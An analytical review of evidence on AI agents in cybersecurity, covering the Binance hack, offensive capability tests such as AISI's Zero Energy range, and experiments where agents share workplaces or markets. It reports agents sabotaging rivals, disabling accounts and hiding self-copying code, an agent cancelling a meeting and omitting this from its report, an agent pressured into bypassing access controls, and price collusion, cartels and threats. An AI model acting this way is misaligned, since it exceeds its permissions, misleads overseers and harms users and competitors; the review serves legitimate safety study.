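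On October 20, the attackers used the AI tool and the second engineer's computer to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises payments from Binance's wallets. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes and then moved on to others.

Commentators disagreed about how much AI had to do with the hack. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames employees' "vibe coding", which means having an AI write software from plain-language requests. The first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool in June, but clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a popular non-AI program for installing software. People looking for any other developer tool could have made the same mistake.

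Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). He argues that every other step used established methods, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad, and that none of them required a model. Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, so Segal has an interest in how companies understand the attack. But his reading fits the published sequence of events better than Landymore's.

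A third view is that the attackers relied on AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts told Bloomberg North Korean hackers may use models to research targets and deceive employees. Nobody has confirmed this, although the article's headline presents it as fact. Sabin (2026) reports in *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* that researchers at Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency, concluded from the speed of the transactions that the thieves had automated them, but an ordinary script can do that without AI.

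The published accounts of the case do not explain what the hijacked tool was for, what access it had or how the attackers got it to help them. If it could act on other engineers' machines, it may have been a confused deputy, using its authority on behalf of whoever controlled the second engineer's laptop. The attackers may instead have just found a useful credential in it. The remedy depends on which of these happened, and so does how much it matters that the tool used AI.

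Some details of the attack may never be known. Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said that the attackers used a "self-destruct mechanism" that erased their tools and traces as they went. The investigators also see different parts of the attack. Binance dates the preparation from June, while TRM Labs, another firm that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, found that it began only 36 hours before the theft. Both could be right if TRM Labs means preparations visible in the transaction records. Similarly, Chainalysis found that the thieves took billions in as little as 20 minutes, but AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that they were still withdrawing funds nearly four hours after they started.

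The news accounts even disagree about the interview. Constantin describes a video call with the supposed chief executive, while Landymore describes a follow-up interview by text. The difference would matter to anyone trying to work out whether the attackers used AI to fake a face.

The FBI and the US Secret Service blame TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, for the theft (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it. Several private firms that traced the money reached the same conclusion as the FBI, so this attribution is considerably stronger than the one for GTG-1002, for which the public has only Anthropic's word.

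### Why industry surveys are weak evidence

Security companies produced much of the evidence on OpenClaw. They have commercial interests, but their evidence is useful because others could check it. Koi Security identified particular skills in a public marketplace, and within days Antiy examined the same marketplace and found more. Surveys of "agent incidents" can't be checked this way, because they usually ask managers whether their company has had a problem, and the answers can't be traced to any event.

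In a typical survey from 2025, SailPoint found that 80 percent of companies had seen their AI agents take unintended actions. SailPoint sells software for managing access to company systems, so it gains customers if readers find the number alarming. An unintended action could be a leak of customer records or a meeting booked in the wrong room, and respondents may also have counted chatbot errors. The true rate of serious incidents could therefore be far below 80 percent. However, the rate of undetected incidents could be higher than anyone reported, since many victims of the laboratories' agents learned of the break-ins from the laboratories.

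Counts from a company's own customers have a similar weakness. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, chief executive of Pindrop Security, told Sabin that North Koreans made up 1 in 47 job applications across Pindrop's customers this year, up from 1 in 343 last year, which would be a sevenfold increase. But companies that suspect fake applicants are more likely to buy Pindrop's product, and Pindrop may have become better at spotting them. Either would raise the figure even if the number of North Korean applicants stayed the same.

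Public databases can also include cases where no harm has occurred. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026), an entry added in March 2026, describes a new product that lets agents trade cryptocurrency. Nothing had gone wrong. The entry, which has an AI-written summary, was included because the product might plausibly cause financial harm in future. The monitor distinguishes such hazards from incidents, but a count of all its entries would overstate the number of incidents.

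## Tests of how well agents find and exploit software flaws

Unlike incident reports and surveys, a test can measure how often agents succeed, because the organiser chooses the target and records every attempt, including failures. But the success rate applies only to that kind of target, and most test targets are easier to attack than an actively defended network.

Programs could find and exploit software flaws before language models could. In 2016, programs did both without human help in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026, *LLM agents security duality*). In 2024, the best language models could still barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

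Researchers now mainly use three kinds of test. A *cyber range* is a simulated company network built for practice attacks.

| Test | What the agent gets | What counts as success | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task | A small system with a deliberate weakness | Producing the hidden flag | Other machines, and the need to link dozens of steps |
| Search for unknown flaws | Real software or hardware and a security goal | An exploit that achieves the goal | The other protections a company puts around its software |
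| Cyber range | Access to a simulated network | Reaching protected data or taking control of key systems | Usually, staff who investigate alerts and respond |

### Isolated tasks

Capture-the-flag tasks gave an early sign of how fast agents were improving. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time.

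AISI also uses such tasks to estimate how long a task a model can handle. It works out how long a human expert would need for each one, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length doubled every 4.7 months for the best models from late 2024 to February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend.

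By that point the tasks had become too easy to measure the best models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. The estimates also depend on a small number of models, and AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks.

A perfect score can also depend on which flaws the test includes. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on the public benchmark ExploitBench, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. The lower score is a better guide to how the model would handle an unfamiliar flaw.

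Tests with a single flag also don't show which flaws an agent misses. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) scored each reported flaw separately and found that no setup reported all the known flaws in one run. Some setups also produced so many false alarms that repeated testing could become impractical. Capture-the-flag scores are a better guide to agents' value for attack than for defence, because an attacker may need only one exploitable flaw, while a defender wants to find them all.

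### Unknown flaws in real software

Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so testers cannot calculate what share of them an agent found. They can instead give the agent a goal, such as getting past a particular protection, and check whether it succeeds.

Irregular, the company that built the exercises behind Anthropic's four incidents, uses a test called FrontierCyber to measure how well agents find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14 percent with Sol to 63 percent with Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is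 for a model.

Gooding writes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra found exploitable zero-days in web browsers and operating systems by itself. Browsers and operating systems are among the most carefully checked programs in the world, so finding flaws in them is more impressive than finding similar flaws in an obscure application.

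The Hugging Face breach is further evidence that agents can find unknown flaws, and it involved systems in daily use. But hundreds of agents took part and most of their actions failed, so the breach shows what agents can achieve with many attempts, not how often one agent would succeed.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps, ending with the theft of sensitive data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

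The network had weak security and no active defenders, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them.

A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial systems that no model had solved before, in three of ten. The improvement on The Last Ones, from three successes to six, could be due to chance, since both results are quite likely if the true rate is somewhere between them.

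GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones three times in ten. Some people had already suggested that Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes their point that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of benchmarks. This comparison is good evidence that Mythos Preview was not unique, but it does little to show that the model was weak.

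AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many recommended security practices. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted way in. The agents began with access to the network but no credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

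AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help. The run counts below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), and the medians come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
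|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, but it could still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have such a streak about one time in twenty. The twelve successes do rule out a rate close to the three in ten that Mythos Preview achieved on a far easier network in April.

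GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, while AISI had allowed up to 100 million in April, so a larger token budget does not explain the difference. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

### What Zero Energy left out

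A configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended by letting them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into external machines. The earlier ranges also assumed that the attacker already had access to the network, so AISI's results provide much more evidence about what agents can do inside a company than about how they would get in.

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no staff or AI system investigated and responded to alerts. AISI had turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September onwards. Zorz adds that the network was small and had no real users, cloud services or legacy systems. The lack of users and legacy systems may have made the attack harder, because careless users and forgotten old machines often give intruders a way in.

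It is hard to say how much live defenders would have helped. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes a comparable test with human attackers. Testers from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gained deep control at two infrastructure organisations, and only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are too few to establish a detection rate, but they show that a security team can miss an intrusion. Agents may be easier to notice than expert humans if they make thousands of failed attempts. Even so, the agents at Hugging Face were inside its systems for about three days before the company found them.

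AISI also tested the models with their safeguards switched off, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not show how the models perform with safeguards on. OpenAI reports that, in tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests designed to talk it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who fails can try again, so OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky.

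Other choices in the test's design may have made the models look less capable than they are. AISI thinks a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve the results. The test is good evidence that the models can take over a well-built network that nobody is monitoring, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed against a company with an alert security team.

### One agent or several

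In a series of papers in 2024, Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues first showed that a single agent could break into websites without being told the flaw, and later that teams of agents did better at exploiting flaws they didn't know about. David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, point out that most earlier systems used one fixed arrangement of agents. Such studies cannot separate the effect of teamwork from that of the model, the tools or the money spent.

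Many researchers still favour teams of agents. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), a review of systems for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), concludes that teams are much better than single agents at dividing up work and at long tasks. But teams also cost more to run. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) cites Anthropic's figure that its team of agents used 3.75 times as many tokens as a similar single agent. A fair comparison would give the single agent the same budget as the team.

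David and Gervais compared five agent arrangements in 600 runs, using the same tools, prompts and budget limit for each. The agents had to find and confirm the one flaw in each of 20 small programs, sometimes with access to the source code and sometimes without. The cost per run below is calculated from the paper's success rates and costs per confirmed flaw.

| Arrangement | Flaw confirmed | Cost per confirmed flaw | Cost per run |
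|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.8% | 5.8 cents | 2.9 cents |
| Three agents with no contact | 64.2% | 14.3 cents | 9.2 cents |
| Three agents that vote | 45.8% | 21.2 cents | 9.7 cents |
| A planner that directs specialists | 36.7% | 11.5 cents | 4.2 cents |
| A planner plus a separate searcher | 51.7% | 15.5 cents | 8.0 cents |

Three agents with no contact found the most flaws but cost about three times as much as one agent, even though the budget limit was the same. This arrangement amounts to running a single agent three times and keeping the best result, so its advantage comes entirely from the extra attempts.

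At least one of the three attempts succeeded 64 percent of the time, compared with the 88 percent expected if each had an independent 50.8 percent chance of success. The rate was lower largely because the agents tended to fail on the same programs. Adding agents helped most when the agents could not see the source code, raising the success rate from 33 to 53 percent.

None of the coordinated setups clearly beat a single agent, and all of them cost more. The setup with a planner did worst, partly because its specialists tested only the planner's first guess, while a single agent could work through its own list of guesses.

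But the study was a poor test of what a real team could do. No program was longer than 44 lines, so there was little work to divide, and agents could not share what they found as they worked. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

The agents in the Hugging Face breach shared their discoveries and together did things that one of them could not have done alone. But nobody tested a single agent with the whole group's budget, and such an agent might have found the same credentials and exploits. David and Gervais cite research on general reasoning in which some of the apparent benefits of teams disappeared once single agents could use as many tokens as the teams.

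The controlled evidence therefore suggests that a team of agents helps mainly by making more attempts. Sharing discoveries may also make a team more capable on long attacks, but researchers would need to compare one agent with a communicating team, given the same budget, on a range like Zero Energy to establish this.

### Flaws found and repaired

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview. Wiz, the Google-owned security company that found the flaw in Moltbook, offers free AI scanning to operators of infrastructure such as railways and hospitals (Geller, 2026, *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities in railroads*).

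The number of software flaws being fixed has grown quickly. In a speech in early November, Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, and that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

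Horne credits AI with making this work faster, but these totals do not separate the flaws AI found from those people found. They also include repairs that developers have released but users may not have installed. A hospital that updates its machines twice a year may remain exposed for months after developers release a repair.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues in its *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026) summarises the reasoning in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's agent can easily tell whether an exploit has worked, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender's agent often has no clear sign of success, and it acts on systems the company needs. If it installs a faulty update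 or blocks the wrong traffic, it can cause the same kind of outage as an attack. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, which slows defence.

This argument is convincing for the daily defence of a network, but much weaker for finding flaws in software. In that work, a defender's agent gets the same clear signal as an attacker's, and developers can test a repair before they release it. Developers of closed software also have the source code, which attackers usually lack. In David and Gervais's experiment, agents confirmed the flaw in 67 percent of runs with the source code and 33 percent without it. Developers of open-source software don't have this advantage, because everyone can read the code.

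Attackers may not need new flaws. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the weaknesses involved were new, according to Martin.

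Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. Both statements can be true if attackers are mostly using AI to exploit old flaws faster and more cheaply. In that case, the thousands of fixes for newly discovered flaws do little to stop current attacks, though they may prevent worse ones later.

For now, attackers probably gain more against organisations that are slow to install updates or careless with passwords. Developers who search their own code before each release could gain more over time, since attackers can't use flaws that have already been removed. How long attackers keep their advantage depends more on how quickly organisations install updates than on how quickly agents find flaws.

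After the Zero Energy result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* called on all organisations to reconsider their risks. Chismon advises them to start by using AI where mistakes do little damage, such as summarising reports of new threats for human analysts. Before they automate anything else, they should consider how far its effects would reach, how predictable it is and whether they could reverse it. The NCSC is itself building a system of agents, called Cyber Shield, to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, but Chismon acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defence safe enough to rely on.

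## Experiments on agents that share a workplace or a market

Agents can interfere with one another even when nobody attacks them and none of them has been told to hack anything. They may need the same server, edit the same files or sell the same product. Researchers have built small workplaces and markets to study this, and have recorded sabotage, price collusion and overloaded systems.

There are two main explanations. One is that an agent without information about the other agents may mistake their work for faults or attacks. The other is that agents tend to escalate or collude even when they understand the situation. The difference matters because a shared message channel would supply the missing information but could also make collusion easier, just as one helped the agents in the Hugging Face breach cooperate.

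### Three agents and one backend

The broadest set of experiments is in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). In one of them, Anthropic started three copies of the same Claude model and told each to rewrite the same Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) in a different language. None of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic let them work for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model. It had seen similar behaviour in real use.

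Copies of every model soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them, and they began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work. Agents disabled rivals' accounts, repeatedly shut down rivals' programs, and disguised harmful code, some of which copied itself, as another agent's.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all of them agreed on a solution. The remaining runs never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

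The 98 percent figure understates how aggressively Mythos 5 acted. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and only later reversed what it had done, so a company would still have had to deal with the lockout.

Runs ended well when agents worked out that their colleagues had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In these runs, the agents left notes for one another in the shared files, apologised, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to intervene. "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," an Opus 4.8 agent wrote about a program it had hidden.

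In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see which programming language made the application perform best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for, even though the choice belonged to the users.

This experiment gives mixed support to the missing-information explanation. The agents started out unaware of one another, and the fights often ended once they understood one another. But an agent has to notice a rival before it can sabotage it, and the older models mostly kept fighting. A Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the others' access while noting that this might harm "real colleagues". Anthropic reports no comparison with agents that knew about one another from the start, which would have been the most direct test.

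### Agents that notice the conflict

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating what agents know from what they choose to do. It contains 268 situations in which an agent needs something that an existing task is using, such as disk space, a network port or a meeting room. It tested 17 models in three harnesses. In 44.5 percent of runs, the agent completed its own task and made the existing one fail.

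In one run, Qwen3.8-Max had to book a room for eight people, but a team's regular meeting occupied the only suitable one. The agent cancelled the meeting, booked the room and reported only that the booking had succeeded. In 31.9 percent of the deliberate takeovers that Xie and colleagues checked, the agent's final report likewise mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it.

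Agents deliberately interfered with the existing task in 68.5 percent of the runs in which they explicitly recognised the conflict, and in 36.1 percent of the others. If missing information caused the harm, the first figure should be lower than the second. Knowing about somebody else's work is therefore often not enough to stop an agent from interfering with it. The difference does not prove that recognition makes agents more aggressive, because an agent usually has to find out what is blocking it before it can remove the obstacle.

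Xie and colleagues also tested changes to the instructions. Asking agents not to affect existing work reduced deliberate interference by about 7 percentage points, to 50 percent, while allowing them to stop other programs raised it by about 8 points. Neither instruction had much effect on how often agents recognised the conflict, so the instructions mainly affected what agents did once they recognised it. This is evidence that disposition influences interference, although most cases ran only once under each instruction.

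The existing tasks in these tests were ordinary programs or bookings that could not reply or negotiate. The results therefore apply better to an agent that finds an unknown program in its way than to two agents that can talk. Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often this happens in real workplaces.

### A manager that refuses to accept failure

One agent can also pressure another into breaking security rules. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes tests in a fictional company whose agents did office work. In one test, a lead agent asked an analyst agent for information from an internal document. When the analyst reported that it did not have permission to read the document, the lead agent invented an emergency and ordered it to exploit any weakness it could find. The analyst then bypassed the access control and retrieved the document.

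Nobody had asked either agent to hack anything, but the designers had encouraged the lead agent to apply pressure. Its instructions, shown in Irregular's full report, included "Do not take no for an answer!" and told it to have its subordinates work creatively around obstacles. Missing information cannot explain the result, since the analyst had clearly reported the restriction. Researchers could test how much the instructions contributed by removing those lines and leaving everything else the same.

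Irregular's summary reports only that agents behaved offensively in "a meaningful fraction of runs", which is too vague to compare with the rates in other studies. Its other two tests began with a harmful request from a user, so they are weaker evidence of trouble that arises among agents. In one, an agent that had to download malware was likely to stop when security software blocked the file, though it succeeded in one case.

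### Sellers that do not compete

Economists often study price competition with the *Bertrand game*, in which sellers of similar products choose their prices and buyers prefer the cheapest. Suppose three sellers each pay $10 for an item and sell it for $16, and 100 buyers divide evenly among them. Each seller makes $200 in a round. A seller that cuts its price to $15.99 gets all the buyers and makes $599, so if the game lasts only one round, every seller has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to $10.

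Repeated rounds change this calculation because rivals can retaliate. If one price cut eliminates everyone's future profits, a seller gains $599 once by undercutting but would make $600 over three rounds by keeping its price high. Sellers can therefore keep prices high without any agreement, as long as each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut.

Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they watched a public list of prices and matched one another to the penny.

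Matching prices do not prove collusion, because vigorous competition can also produce identical prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses a better measure. It compares prices late in a 300-round game with the price that rational competitors would set in a single round and the price that a monopolist would set. Anthropic does not give this comparison for its agents without a channel, so its evidence of collusion is much stronger for the agents that made explicit agreements.

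Other studies support the finding that agents can keep prices high. According to *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), language-model agents kept prices high even when the cheapest seller took the whole market, a setting in which standard pricing algorithms typically compete profits away. The paper avoids the word "collusion" because of its meaning in competition law.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of similar agents that cared about future profits kept prices above the competitive level. A single instruction to avoid collusion, with no explanation of how, brought prices close to the product's cost and below the level expected from rational competitors. Collusion also weakened when the paired agents differed in how much they valued future profits, but not when they differed only in model size.

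Missing information does not explain these results well. The agents knew enough about their rivals to match their prices, and a private channel let them make the arrangement explicit. The instruction changed their behaviour even though it contained no new information about the market. It worked much better than the protective instruction in *ClashBench*, perhaps because a seller can always obey by lowering its price, while an agent that gives up a resource may fail its task.

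Training also affects how agents treat competitors. Anderson describes tests of Claude models in Vending-Bench Arena, where agents run competing vending-machine businesses. After Anthropic introduced new training, Claude formed cartels, lied and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to make the model resistant to hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. This is some of the best evidence that such behaviour depends on a model's disposition, because Anthropic changed the model and not what it knew about its rivals. It also suggests that training agents to defend themselves can make them treat competitors less ethically.

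### Many agents make the same choice

Agents can cause trouble because they are alike, even when they neither fight nor collude. In an early version of an Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a software project the same name. When Anthropic asked another group of agents to make something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program and ran into similar problems, although they could have talked to one another.

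Agents that make the same decision about a limited resource can stop a whole system. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, which shouldn't be taken as typical, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

Missing information is a good explanation for this case, because frequent requests make sense for an agent that has the system to itself, and these agents had no way to agree on turns. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could settle on common rules, but warns that its success would depend on the model and its instructions. In another Anthropic test, agents that could communicate played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if all do it.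 Despite communicating, the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

Habits that agents share can also distort a market. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft simulation in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never chose the third. Replying quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so businesses would gain more from answering faster than from improving their products.

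Agents with more information can make worse decisions. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the benefit to customers by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted a poor early offer. When the search supplied only the three best matches, the best models came close to the ideal result. The study used models from 2025 and did not report collusion.

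Some interactions continue because nobody has told the agents when to stop. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents email, a chat service and their own computers for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. One researcher told two agents to respond whenever the other posted. They kept talking for at least nine days and designed their own rules for coordination. The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, less than a thousandth of GPT-6.2 Astra's median use in a Zero Energy run. One agent also set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely.

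In an earlier attempt, an agent called Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code to compare the two. Another agent noticed the mistake but did not intervene, and Flux took about six minutes to sort out the confusion. This was clearly a failure of information and involved no hostility or collusion.

People can misread these situations too. An owner once shut Flux down to end what looked like an endless loop, but a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. Shapira and colleagues chose their cases to show that failures are possible, so the study doesn't show how often they occur. In a more encouraging case from the study, one agent warned another that a researcher might be manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy.

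### Trusting too much and too little

Giving agents more information helps only if they can judge whether it is reliable. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as choosing a route, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but it could detect the lies by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85 percent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent.

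Another test required agents to trust information that only one of them had. Groups of four chose between two options, such as job candidates or investments. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Anthropic ran this test 400 times with each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right.

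Most groups chose the right option less than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss, because the shared facts misled them and discussion did not correct the mistake. Either the members with decisive facts did not emphasize them, or the others gave those facts too little weight. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports consistent failures on problems of the same kind and provides 65 of them as a benchmark.

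A change that helps an agent on one of these two tests can hurt it on the other. An agent that becomes more sceptical of everyone may catch the lying scout but ignore the colleague with the decisive fact. Anthropic argues that people balance trust and scepticism through institutions such as courts and reputations, which agents mostly lack.

### How to separate the explanations

A direct test would tell some agents at the start who else was working and what each had to do, but not tell others. The model, goals and permissions would stay the same. If the informed agents stopped fighting, missing information would be the main cause of the conflict. A second test would keep the information fixed and change only the agents' instructions or training, to measure the effect of disposition. Testing all four combinations of information and disposition would also show whether information helps only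 agents already inclined to cooperate.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers the half of this test that concerns information, but nobody has reported the full test on the backend conflict. The researchers gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. In each task, the two agents added different features to separate copies of the same software, and the researchers then merged their changes. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that added both features.

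Khatua and colleagues compared pairs of agents that could send messages with pairs that could not. Messages reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly increase the success rate. The agents often agreed on which lines of code each would change without agreeing on how their two features should work together.

The researchers then read 50 failed attempts to find the causes. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly explained its work but the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32 percent, an agent broke a promise, and in 26 percent the agents communicated badly. In most of these failures, the agents were not trying to harm each other and had the information, but used it badly.

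This lack of skill may also explain part of the backend conflict. Anthropic suspects that a successful truce depends on whether a model considers how others will react and whether it knows when to stop and ask a person. Considering others' reactions is largely a skill, while knowing when to stop and ask is largely a disposition. Telling agents about one another should therefore prevent some fights, particularly those that begin when an agent mistakenly suspects an attack, but probably not all. The evidence points much more clearly to disposition as the cause of price collusion, because instructions and training changed the behaviour.

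### Whether more capable models coordinate better

Newer Claude models generally did better in Anthropic's cooperative tests, though not always by working together. Anthropic told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 did substantial work on shared files and also had a high acceptance rate. All the games were bad, and giving the agents fixed roles or a chief executive made little difference.

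Working together helped more when the agents did not depend on one another. Anthropic gave 45 Mythos Preview agents a shared forum and told them to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But the separate agents were told to search only the core code, and within that code both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. This agrees with earlier evidence that teams of agents gain mostly from making more attempts. However, the group developed its own specialists and tools, and only 12 flaws were found in both searches.

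*ClashBench* gives a less reassuring picture. These are the results for five of its models, all running in the same harness, Claude Code.

| Model | Deliberately interfered | Completed its task and made the other fail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.6% | 25.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 52.5% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.6% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.4% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 70.2% | 61.2% |

GLM-5.3 did more damage than the older GLM-4.7, and Qwen3.8-Max did more than the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. In both pairs, successful takeovers rose more than attempts to interfere, likely because more capable models more often succeed at what they attempt. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rates of the five models, so a capable model need not be destructive, but it still made the existing task fail in a quarter of its runs.

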